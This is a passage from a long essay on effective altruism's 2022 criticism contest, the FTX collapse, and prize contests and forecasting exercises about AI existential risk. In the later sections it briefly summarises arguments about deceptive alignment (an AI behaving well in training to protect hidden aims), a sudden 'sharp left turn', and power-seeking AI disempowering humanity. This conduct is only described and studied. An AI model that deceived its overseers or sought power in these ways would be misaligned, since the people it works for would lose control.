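Mowshowitz did not think that the organisers had done any of this on purpose. He was almost certain how the wording had affected him, but less sure that each detail affected other people in the same way. A few people did report something similar. Kronopath, a commenter on another blog, had briefly considered entering but was put off for the same reasons. Well after the contest, someone else wrote on the EA Forum that they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique but doubted that the judges would welcome it, and cited Mowshowitz's essay to explain why. The essay itself may have helped to discourage them.

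Mowshowitz later called his essay "largely a failed experiment". He still thought the central idea was important and that winning a lesser prize had in a sense proved his point, but he did not believe he had changed many minds and said he wouldn't bother writing it again. It is hard to say which result would have counted against him, since a larger prize could also have looked like a display of open-mindedness and no prize would have looked like rejection. He evidently thought the result was in doubt, because he had set up a market on a play-money forecasting site about whether he would win at least a second prize. A change in how people at EA organisations solicit or judge criticism would have been better evidence, but nobody seems to have credited his essay with one.

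### Nielsen and EA judo

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, explained why a movement might absorb criticism without feeling threatened by it. He published his long notes on effective altruism (Nielsen 2022) on 2 June, the day after the contest opened, and they won $5,000 even though he wrote that they were not aimed at effective altruists. He admired much about the movement, and wrote with some awe of friends who had saved lives through their donations and of one who had given a kidney to a stranger.

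Nielsen began from a standard definition of EA as using evidence and reason to do the most good possible. If a critic says malaria nets are a poor use of money because economic growth does more for the poor, an effective altruist can reply that this is a disagreement about how to do the most good, and that the critic is therefore taking part in EA. Nielsen called this move "EA judo" because it uses the force of an attack on EA to strengthen EA. In his example, an interview, the economist Russ Roberts presented himself as a sceptic, while Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours repeatedly turned his objections into an ordinary EA discussion about priorities. Nielsen estimated that at least half of the outside criticism he had heard, and probably more, could be answered the same way.

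Nielsen thought this was one of EA's most attractive features. It resembles how scientists use a failed prediction to improve a theory. But he worried about people using it on every criticism. Critics on the left say that powerful white men run EA organisations and reproduce existing power structures. Libertarians say that EA centralises decisions and ignores prices. Others expect ambitious careerists to take over any movement that grows quickly. An effective altruist can answer each of them by promising to do better once somebody supplies evidence and an alternative. Nielsen compared this with the defence that real communism, or a real free market, has never been tried. An idea that keeps running into the same trouble in practice is unworkable, and that is a flaw in the idea itself.

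Nielsen's argument explains more clearly than Mowshowitz's what a contest can miss. A judge who asks how an entry would help EA do more good is already treating the criticism as a way to improve EA, which is the move Nielsen calls "judo". EA is defined broadly enough to absorb almost any correction, so entries it cannot absorb will tend to look unhelpful. Several judges said they had used Nielsen's phrase repeatedly since reading him, so he did change how at least some of them talked about criticism. But the panel also counted it as a weakness that he proposed no alternative to EA, an omission he had acknowledged.

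### Who entered and who won

The judge who described their views as non-consequentialist and leftist was unsurprised that the most vocal online critics had not entered, because someone who thinks EA should disappear has no reason to help improve it. Better rules could not easily have attracted them. The judge most missed ideological critiques, and would have liked well-informed ones from socialists or anarchists. One entry examined the complaint that EA is too white, male and Western, using GiveWell's weighting of different benefits as its case study. The judge thought it deserved at least $5,000, but it won nothing. Even so, the judge had begun as a sceptic and ended more optimistic about the format.

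A later analysis on the EA Forum counted how many of the 31 winners criticised effective altruism itself. To qualify, an entry had to be one that a sceptical outsider might write, or that might lead a member to think less of the movement or consider leaving. Four qualified: Nielsen's notes, Tyler Alterman's account of becoming disillusioned with a life organised entirely around impact, a list of critiques that Abraham Rowe wanted to read, and an essay about leaving room for disillusionment. Together they earned $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. The analysis left out Mowshowitz because he had criticised the contest, not EA.

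The count depends on a strict definition. It excludes Lukas Gloor's top-prize challenge to the moral theory behind much longtermist thinking, and the anonymous list of CEA's failures, which could make a member think less of the movement. It also doesn't account for how many of the 341 entries were fundamental critiques. If only a tenth were, they should have received about a tenth of the money, and the shortage would come from what people submitted.

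Leech thought that many of the sweeping entries were poor. In *What I learned from the criticism contest* (2022) he wrote that almost all the academic papers attacked EA as it was before its turn towards the long term, and that some treated a 2009 book by Peter Singer as the whole movement. He thought that many suggestions would have made EA less distinctive, and that adopting all of them would destroy it. He conceded one broad criticism, which he thought was probably the fairest that outsiders make. The ranking of causes, which he called the heart of EA, rests on philosophical questions with very uncertain answers, and effective altruists do not act as though they know this.

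Leech defended the results by arguing that fundamental criticism takes years to work, but he admitted that "the weakness of the judges" was a smaller part of the explanation. He also quoted Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, who had once thought that critics should concentrate on the community because the core idea of doing the most good was solid and hardly worth arguing about. The episode supports both sides, since Mowshowitz was right that a leading figure had treated the framework as beyond dispute, but Karnofsky later changed his mind.

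### Alexander's reply

The best-known reply is *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (Alexander, 2022), by a psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander. He had drafted most of it before Mowshowitz's essay appeared. He expected somebody to argue that EA accepted small criticisms to keep large ones out. He thought nearly the opposite was true, and that people in power find sweeping criticism easier to take.

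He drew his evidence from his own profession, psychiatry. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2019 meeting, speakers in session after session accused the field of racism, sexism or complicity in an unjust society, and he expected that almost any psychiatrist there would have cheerfully agreed. He thought the charge of racism accused nobody in particular and required little beyond more awareness. He suggested asking the same people why they prescribe esketamine, a newer branded form of the anaesthetic ketamine, to depressed patients instead of ordinary ketamine. This question challenges nothing fundamental, but it starts arguments because it implies that the doctor is failing patients and ought to learn something difficult.

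Alexander saw the same contrast in EA. One Forum post had urged effective altruists to be less individualistic and to see the world as more interconnected. He could have predicted that conclusion, could not think of anyone who would lose status because of it, and did not know what he should do about it. Nuño Sempere's attack on Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants was different in all three respects. It also upset people. In the polite replies, people complained that it was hostile to identifiable individuals and disputed its arithmetic.

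Alexander also thought that specific complaints were the better route to deep change. His example was Newton's theory of gravity, which gave way after small, exact failures, such as an error of about 40 arc-seconds (roughly 0.01 degrees) a century in the orbit of Mercury. A hundred complaints like Sempere's might reveal a general fault in how EA makes decisions, but a call for a new paradigm cannot describe one that nobody has thought of yet. Several readers disputed the history, and Alexander printed their objections in *Highlights From The Comments On Criticism Of Criticism Of Criticism*. They argued that Einstein worked mainly from thought experiments and a sense of what a good theory should look like, and used Mercury afterwards to persuade other physicists. If they are right, Alexander's example shows someone reaching a new paradigm by thinking about the foundations.

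Another reader, who had reviewed a book about failed development projects in Lesotho, made a more damaging point. The reader wrote that general critiques of development work often summarise specific failures that specialists know well, but that are too many to fit in a forum post. A remark about culture that sounds like a platitude to an outsider can remind a specialist of a particular disaster. Alexander agreed with all of this. It weakens his argument that predictable criticism is likely to be empty, because a warning can be predictable when people keep making the same mistake.

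Mowshowitz answered that the psychiatrists were faking. Besides the ritual confession and the quarrel over drugs, he said, a critic could question psychiatry in general and mean it. He expected people at the conference to look strangely at such a critic and find some way to ignore them. This is a good reply, because Alexander had compared specific criticism only with sweeping criticism that nobody intends to act on.

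Kronopath then compared the contest to an imagined one in which the Catholic Church invited essays about its own sins, but a panel of cardinals decided what counted as a sin according to the teachings of Jesus. Anyone who doubted those teachings would not enter. Alexander found this a strong objection and replied with the example of a new pastor who asks his congregation for criticism. The pastor wants to hear that he sings off-key or that there is too little food at the church picnic, but somebody tells him that God does not exist. Alexander thought that the pastor could fairly ignore this, provided that he had said beforehand what sort of criticism he wanted and had at some point thought responsibly about whether God exists.

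The contest did not clearly meet the first condition. Vaintrob and colleagues told entrants that broad criticisms of EA were welcome, though focused ones were especially likely to be new. They also offered $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course. An organisation may limit the criticism it asks for, but the responses then don't prove that it has heard every objection.

The evidence suggests that the judges did not avoid painful criticism, since Sempere and the critic of CEA both won prizes for attacking the judges' own employers. But Alexander's argument undercuts one of his own reasons for thinking that EA likes criticism. He had noted that critical posts were among the most popular on the Forum, and that a case against development aid based on randomised trials had drawn 389 upvotes, when a careful post by a community leader might get 25 to 50. If people readily upvote painless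 criticism, their upvotes are weak evidence that they listen to criticism.

### The entry about Bankman-Fried

*The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, an entry by Sven Rone, argued that a movement which relies on very rich donors has a reason to adopt opinions that suit them. His main example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose money was paying for the contest's prizes and who had pledged to give his whole fortune to causes that EA favours. Rone complained that 80,000 Hours had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably despite the conflict of interest his donations created, and that EA did not appear to recognise the problem. He added that friendship, prestige and influence can also distort judgement.

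The entry won nothing, but when the results came out, one of the judges included it in a public list of submissions that were worth reading but had missed the final cut. The judge had hesitated over it and did not accept all its claims, but thought that relying on a few sources of money was an important risk to the community's thinking, and noted that the essay did not seem to be on the Forum already. A reader of the results asked more bluntly whether any of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams, Ponzi schemes and money laundering in the crypto markets, and why effective altruists were not more curious about it. The reader offered to apologise if there was a good explanation. Somebody replied with a link to Rone.

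FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, just over a month after the results. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use FTX customers' money, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. On the EA Forum, someone asked how all the "showy self-criticism contests" had failed to uncover this. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay thought it had aged extremely well, because the top prizes had gone to long, tidy suggestions for incremental change while the judges ignored the one person pointing towards the real problem.

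One of the judges replied that hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was, and that powerful investment firms with their own money at stake had missed it too. This is a good answer to the charge that the contest should have found the fraud, because a writing contest is a poor way to find a secret hole in a company's accounts. Rone's argument did not depend on FTX being dishonest, and the reader who asked about scams suspected Bankman-Fried of profiting from other people's crimes, not of taking his own customers' money.

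But investors who misjudge a company lose only what they put into it, and they can spread their money over many companies. EA had more to lose than its grants, because it had held Bankman-Fried up as a model of earning money in order to give it away, and it could not easily spread that risk. People could see how much depended on one man without knowing about the fraud. Rone had written about this dependence, and Cremer had already asked MacAskill for conflict-of-interest reporting.

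The same judge also listed warnings that had been public. Ben Delo, an earlier crypto billionaire with links to EA, had pleaded guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, an American law against money laundering. Bankman-Fried had described one kind of crypto investment in a way that sounded to the financial columnist Matt Levine like a Ponzi scheme. He had also said that he would bet about five times as much as the Kelly rule recommends. This rule gives the share of your money to stake on a favourable bet to make your money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Somebody who keeps staking more than about twice that share will usually lose almost everything, even though each bet is favourable on average. A person who reasons like that may still be honest, but other people should hesitate before making plans that depend on his fortune.

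The rules made it harder for entrants to put these things together. Vaintrob and colleagues had cautioned against criticising a specific individual's actions or questioning their motives, especially without asking the person first, and had urged entrants to concentrate on ideas. This was sensible, since an open contest with cash prizes could easily attract personal attacks. They also suggested taking complaints unsuitable for publication to CEA's community health team. But the caution discouraged scrutiny of a donor whose character and business methods were what mattered. The rules on conflicts of interest covered the judges but not the sponsor, so if Rone had won, Bankman-Fried's foundation would have paid him for criticising Bankman-Fried.

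The FTX collapse supports Alexander's view at least as well as Mowshowitz's. A person could accept all 21 assumptions on Mowshowitz's list and still conclude that EA should check its donors. Rone's essay named a donor and an organisation that stood to be embarrassed, which is the kind of specific criticism that Alexander expected to hurt. One Forum user, whose criticism about power in EA had had no effect, observed that people were open to intellectual discussion, such as pointing out an error in a formula, but less open to practical complaints or to anything about particular individuals. The collapse also gives Mowshowitz some support, because his list included EA's belief in itself and its concern for its reputation, and he had warned about insiders who judge where money and status should go.

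The judge who defended the contest thought the real failure came afterwards. Several entries had touched on the problem, and at least two earlier Forum posts had raised it. An earlier comment had too, although its author apparently deleted it after many readers voted it down. In this judge's view, EA had no reliable way to turn a concern into a decision, so members had to trust the leaders to take it seriously. Another commenter asked whether it had been anyone's job to consider what should change because of the entries. If it was nobody's job, a first prize for Rone would have made his argument better known but probably would not have changed FTX's grants.

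A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought people had expected too much of the contest. The commenter argued that critics with serious objections had already made them and the movement already had reasons for rejecting them, so a contest was unlikely to produce anything both fundamental and persuasive. At best, the commenter wrote, $100,000 might buy clearer accounts of faults the community already knew how to accept but had not yet fixed. Lin's review and the deworming critique suggest this is slightly too pessimistic, but it describes many of the winners well.

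### After the collapse

In January 2023 a group of effective altruists posted *Doing EA Better* on the Forum under the name ConcernedEAs. They argued that EA is very open to shallow critiques, which suggest technical adjustments in the movement's own language, but much less open to deep ones, which criticise prominent people or their ideas and imply that major changes are needed. This definition covers both sides of the earlier dispute, because it treats attacks on a framework and attacks on a powerful person as unwelcome for the same reason. The group also argued that EA was too uniform, too hierarchical and too dependent on a few rich donors, and they proposed more transparent and democratic control of funding. They stayed anonymous, which suggests they thought it was risky to disagree openly.

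Much of what EA's institutions did next was legal and financial. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of CEA and 80,000 Hours, hired an outside law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX, and reported that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Its British and American charities agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, as much as they had received from FTX in 2022. These steps dealt with the consequences of one donor's crimes. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much the institutions improved their checks on donors and their handling of conflicts of interest, because that depends on how staff apply internal policies when offered a very large gift.

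It is also unclear what became of the prize money. The organisers had told winners to expect a message by 8 October, which left about a month to pay them before the bankruptcy. Any prize still unpaid by then would have been at risk, because the Future Fund's staff resigned the day before FTX filed and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Winners who had already been paid might have had to return the money, since American bankruptcy law sometimes lets an estate recover money that a company gave away in the two years before it failed, though it is not clear that FTX's estate pursued any of the prizes.

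In *Prizes for EA red teaming*, a Forum user asked whether there would be another contest. The user thought the first had been quite an effective way of getting helpful criticism, and understood that it had been "shut down" because FTX had funded it. That cannot be quite right, because the judges had announced the winners before FTX collapsed, but the loss of the sponsor may explain why CEA did not run the contest again.

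## Prizes for changing funders' minds about AI risk

On 23 September 2022, three weeks after entries to the criticism contest closed, its funder, the FTX Future Fund, offered far larger sums to anyone who could show that the fund was wrong about AI. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgement calls that outsiders had not examined closely enough. They thought it quite possible that AI was "a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and expected the answer to change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

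They also wanted to test the common complaint that speculation about advanced AI was foolish and that experts could easily explain why if they took the time. Prizes of up to $1.5 million would give those experts an incentive to do so.

### The Future Fund's stated odds

The team began by writing down its beliefs. AI counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it would transform the world about as much as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and his colleagues and donors did not necessarily share them.

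| Question | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or drastically curtails its future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

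Beckstead meant these as fair betting odds. Leaving aside the difficulty of collecting, he would have thought $15 a fair price for a ticket that paid $100 if humanity lost control of AGI in this way, with a refund if AGI had not arrived by 2070. An essay that persuaded him the ticket was worth only $7, or as much as $35, would have won $500,000.

Bayes' theorem shows roughly how persuasive the essay had to be. Evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To bring Beckstead from 15 per cent to 7, an entrant needed evidence about 2.3 times as likely if the catastrophe doesn't happen as if it does. Getting him below 3 per cent required a factor of nearly 6, and getting him above 75 per cent required a factor of 17 in the other direction. The largest prize was therefore easier for a sceptic to win than for a pessimist.

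Smaller prizes did not require Beckstead to change his mind as much. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and the same for a standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 to at least three more.

The fund's staff would judge the entries. They did not promise to read them all, would rely partly on people they trusted to point out entries that deserved attention, and would neither explain their decisions nor hear appeals. They admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge a mistake. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, who could recommend a prize for an entrant the staff had wrongly passed over. If the entrant had deserved $500,000 or $1.5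 million, the fund would pay $200,000 or more. But the panel would see only entries that had attracted many votes or nominations, so it might never see an entry from a critic the community ignored.

Beckstead asked readers to predict why the prize might fail. David Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted judges who worried less about AI than a typical effective altruist. Other readers wanted the staff to read every entry, or thought that three months was long enough only for people who already had an argument prepared. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run the forum LessWrong, had started to write a case for a higher risk, but felt stuck because he didn't know which beliefs Beckstead's view depended on. He assumed that they had read most of the same arguments, so their disagreement must come from some other belief he couldn't identify.

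The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that critics had tried this before. Open Philanthropy had paid outside experts to review the reports that Beckstead relied on. One report, by Tom Davidson, considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of such growth at "Like 0% low", and another growth specialist thought it very unlikely. Holden Karnofsky still wrote that he believed the wider argument more strongly after the reviews. The blogger thought experts would be more likely to enter if someone explained why these reviews had failed to persuade. Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review, and that the reviewers had praised his work more than the quotations suggested. He thought the reviews had shown that he and his colleagues understood the main considerations, even if some experts still disagreed.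 That is a reasonable use of a review, but it also shows that a funder can become more confident after commissioning reviews that strongly disagree with its position.

Nobody found out whether Beckstead would have behaved differently, because FTX went bankrupt six weeks before the deadline. He had resigned with the rest of the team, and he wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. The contest had already prompted some criticism of the arguments for AI risk. Posts under the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* tag include Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI and an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI will change the world but not take it over.

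### Open Philanthropy's contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy promised its own contest so that work already under way would not go to waste. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) praised the Future Fund's competition as a kind of openness to criticism that was good for the AI, longtermist and EA communities. Schukraft, who organised the new contest, thus linked it to the reputation and health of those communities as well as to his employer's beliefs. One commenter, who feared that EA was becoming "an echo chamber", welcomed the contest as a chance to test that fear, assuming that some of the judges would again be outsiders.

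The contest rules that Open Philanthropy (2023) published in March left every decision to its own employees. It withheld their names so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. In other respects, the rules improved on the Future Fund's. A screening panel would read every essay without knowing who had written it and advance all those written in good faith. Judges would choose at least 24 finalists, and then six winners who would share $225,000.

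Each essay had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of it. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it uncovered considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one third on how far it clarified the concepts behind them. An essay could win without shifting anyone's best guess, for instance by widening or narrowing a judge's uncertainty or by identifying a crux for further research.

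Open Philanthropy also published the range of the judges' estimates. They put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and about 45 per cent, the same two figures to which the Future Fund had hoped entrants would move Beckstead. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ran from about 5 to about 50 per cent. Colleagues in one organisation already disagreed by more than the change of opinion that the Future Fund had thought worth half a million dollars. This counts against the idea that the organisation's staff all repeated one opinion, but none of the judges shared the view of many sceptics that the risk is negligible.

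The contest attracted 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) announced the winners that September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. At least one entrant to the earlier prize said he would almost certainly not have written his essay without the money.

### What the winners argued

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish won one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, for *AGI and the EMH*, an essay of January 2023. The initials stand for the efficient-market hypothesis, the view that prices already reflect what investors collectively know. They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People save less if they expect to be dead, and also if they expect to be much richer, and when fewer people want to save, borrowers have to offer more. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

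r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate; ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it; g is economic growth; and σ measures how much people want to even out their consumption over time. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, the real rate would rise from 3 per cent to 31 if people were certain that growth would rise from 2 to 30 per cent a year. The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and Britain sold a 50-year bond at minus 2.4 per cent in 2021.

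Chow and colleagues offered two readings. If markets are right, transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years. If markets are wrong, anyone worried about AI can borrow cheaply to pay for safety work, or profit by betting that rates will rise. They preferred to treat the argument, which favoured later dates, as one model among several, but thought it the best outside evidence on the subject.

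Their argument is stronger against people who are nearly certain of an imminent transformation than against someone like Beckstead. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a 20-year bond will be worthless to its owner, because the owner will be dead or too rich to care, investors should pay about 20 per cent less for it. That raises its annual interest rate by only about 1.1 percentage points, less than the American 30-year rate rose during 2022 alone. An EA Forum reply objected that investors who expect AGI soon cannot hope to enjoy the winnings from a bet on it, so they should spend more now, and no individual can spend enough to move the market. Halperin was still explaining the idea in *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk.

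The other first prize went to Pope (2023), for *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Some pessimists expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly leap ahead during training. They argue by analogy with human evolution that training could produce something inside the system that improves far faster than the training process. Natural selection slowly produced brains that could learn much faster than selection worked, and civilisation then developed in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

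Pope thought human evolution was a poor comparison for AI development. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection only slightly alters the traits of the next generation. Humans escaped this loss and leapt ahead once culture let them pass on knowledge. Engineers already keep what a model learns in training, so Pope saw no reason for AI to make a similar leap. If he is right, people would have more warning as systems became dangerous, which would make disaster less likely.

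One LessWrong reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* accepted its account of human history but not its application to AI. The reader suspected that an AI system might cross a threshold of understanding after which everything it had absorbed from the internet would suddenly become far more useful, much as science sped up human progress long after culture began. Two critics wrote full replies because the essay had won a prize. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote one of them, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. The other disputed the biology, since animals pass on some of what they acquire by non-genetic routes, including parental teaching and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. The prize therefore got people to examine the argument in public, although the judges had not explained which parts of it had impressed them.

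David Wheaton won a second prize of $37,500 for arguing that "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system behaves well in training only to protect hidden aims, has less than a 1 per cent chance of arising by default. Zach Freitas-Groff won the same amount for trying to estimate the risk of an AI takeover from comparable past events. Michael Cohen won a third prize of $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Alex Bates, who had earlier examined uncertainty in GiveWell's models, won the other third prize for work on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk.

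### Whether the judges changed their minds

One Forum user guessed from this list that Open Philanthropy had become less worried. Another was upset that it seemed to be relaxing just when the problem was most urgent. Schukraft answered that the organisation did not have a single view, and that he would not read the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton" even among the judges. He wrote that the judges had been looking for the best challenges to their position, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges.

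That explains why the winners were sceptics, but not why they had so little effect. Under the rules, most of the marks were for changing beliefs, and the winners leaned the same way, so their effects probably did not cancel out. The most likely explanation is that the scores were relative. Six essays had to win, so the judges could reward those that had moved them most even if none had moved them far. In that case, the Future Fund's larger prizes would have gone unclaimed. Schukraft added in the announcement that judges had sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected.

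The judges may have had good reason to change their views only slightly, because they had thought about AI for years and some had probably met versions of the arguments before. But readers could not check how much the judges' views had changed, because the panel published no second set of probabilities. One reader asked whether any essay had changed a judge's central estimate, widened a distribution or identified a crux, which were possibilities mentioned in the rules. There seems to have been no detailed public answer. Another reader complained that almost nobody would know what to do with the essays without knowing which points the judges had found useful.

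It is equally hard to find a grant that changed because of the contest. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) still hosts Schukraft's announcement, with a note that some of the content may be outdated but no account of what followed. The clearest change in funding was outside the contest, when Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) for the XPT, its tournament between specialists and superforecasters. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament itself, but in December 2022 it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for FRI's later research. So it was willing to support people whose results went against its views, though it made the larger commitment before the contest began.

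### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

The Future Fund had also started a more direct test, which Open Philanthropy took over after the collapse. It examined a report by Joe Carlsmith, an Open Philanthropy researcher, on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Beckstead had relied on this report for his 15 per cent. Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment $231,000, slightly more than the whole essay prize pool, to have superforecasters review the report and make their own forecasts.

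Carlsmith split his argument into six premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true, so multiplying their probabilities gives the risk. The first concerns systems that can plan, understand their strategic position and outperform people at important tasks. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares his original figures with the superforecasters' final ones.

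| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power against people's wishes and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
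| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplied together, their figures imply twice Carlsmith's probability that people will have both the means and the motive to build systems that are hard to make safe. But Carlsmith gave a 26 per cent chance that such systems would do enormous damage and go on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters' figures imply just over 1 per cent. They apparently expected people to notice the trouble and stop it. As Carlsmith pointed out, the last premise is partly a question of ethics, so forecasting skill cannot settle whether a future controlled by AI would be worthless.

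The overall figure of 1 per cent is less reliable than it looks. Multiplying the superforecasters' six figures gives about 0.2 per cent. The median of the reviewers' first, independent estimates was 0.3 per cent, with one reviewer at 0.000002 per cent and another at 15 per cent. The group's figure reached 1 per cent after discussion, though other superforecasters had joined by then. When asked a simpler question, the superforecasters gave a 6 per cent chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 through loss of control.

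That last question closely resembles the Future Fund's. If Beckstead had adopted the superforecasters' answer, his estimate would have fallen from 15 per cent to below 7 per cent, the threshold for a $500,000 prize. On AGI by 2043, the superforecasters gave 12 per cent and Beckstead 20, a difference slightly too small for a prize. On AGI by 2100, their estimates were the same.

Carlsmith reported that his view had shifted somewhat, but not heavily. The reviewers' written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far ahead, and he had already known that many thoughtful people put the risk lower. He conceded that if higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, lower ones ought to make him less worried. He also suspected that good forecasters' advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations everyone already knows.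 This undermines his first reason, because that skill would show up more in their estimates than in their written arguments.

One Forum commenter called the exercise at least mostly an outside check on what the big EA organisations thought was the best use of the movement's money. Very few people had commented, and the commenter wished more had noticed the exercise.

### What outsiders could see

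The Future Fund's contest would have made a change of mind easiest to recognise, since a payment of $500,000 would have shown that a named person had moved past a published number. The contest was weaker at exposing a refusal to change. Only Beckstead knew what he believed after reading an essay, and the superforecasters could do no more than recommend a prize of their own. Readers can judge Carlsmith's reasons for staying where he was, because his response gives his six numbers, the outsiders' six numbers and his account of the difference. But he did not publish a revised probability, so his "somewhat" might mean a fall of a tenth or a third.

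Open Philanthropy's contest relied most on the judges' own accounts of whether the essays had changed their minds. This would have been easy to fix. Each judge could have written down two probabilities before reading the essays and two afterwards, and the organisation could have published both sets without names, as it had already done with the range of the judges' estimates.

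## The 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its organisers asked specialists and superforecasters how likely humanity was to die out by 2100, had them debate the question, and tracked how their forecasts changed. Open Philanthropy's judges, by contrast, never published what they believed before and after reading the contest essays.

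In the summer of 2021, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to run the tournament. Karger explained their reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the main risks in *The Precipice*, and many people were quoting them. Covid had made pandemics vivid, and some people claimed to have predicted one. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of informed people expected. They also wanted to study how to get useful forecasts of very unlikely events, because most forecasting research concerns events with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent.

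Karger did not mention critics of EA among these reasons, and the project had links to the movement's institutions. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute had published *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a technical report that explained why ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions. The clearest connection to the charge of groupthink is in a later summary of the AI results, where Rose Hadshar and FRI suggested that superforecasters may be "less subject to biases such as groupthink" than specialists. The XPT can therefore serve as a test of the charge, though its organisers don't seem to have designed it as one.

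### The four stages

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from all the fields working together. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams and asked the two groups to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote more than five million words.

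All participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction.

A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction meant humanity died out or fell below 5,000 people. Both definitions are narrower than existential catastrophe as the term is used by Ord or by Cremer and Kemp. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left nearly everyone alive, that would count as neither.

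### Paying for answers about 2100

Forecasting tournaments usually pay people whose forecasts turn out to be right. The organisers could do this for questions about the next few years, but few participants will be alive to collect a prize in 2100, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those who came closest to the two groups' actual answers got the best scores.

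Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but expects the typical superforecaster to say 0.5 per cent and the typical expert to say 3 per cent. She will score well if she predicts their forecasts accurately, whatever her own forecast is. She therefore has a reason to understand views she rejects and no financial reason to hide her own view if it is unpopular. But the score doesn't directly reward her for an accurate forecast of her own. The method is useful if people who can predict the views of careful forecasters also tend to make better forecasts themselves. Hadshar cites evidence of this link for short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for a forecast about 2100.

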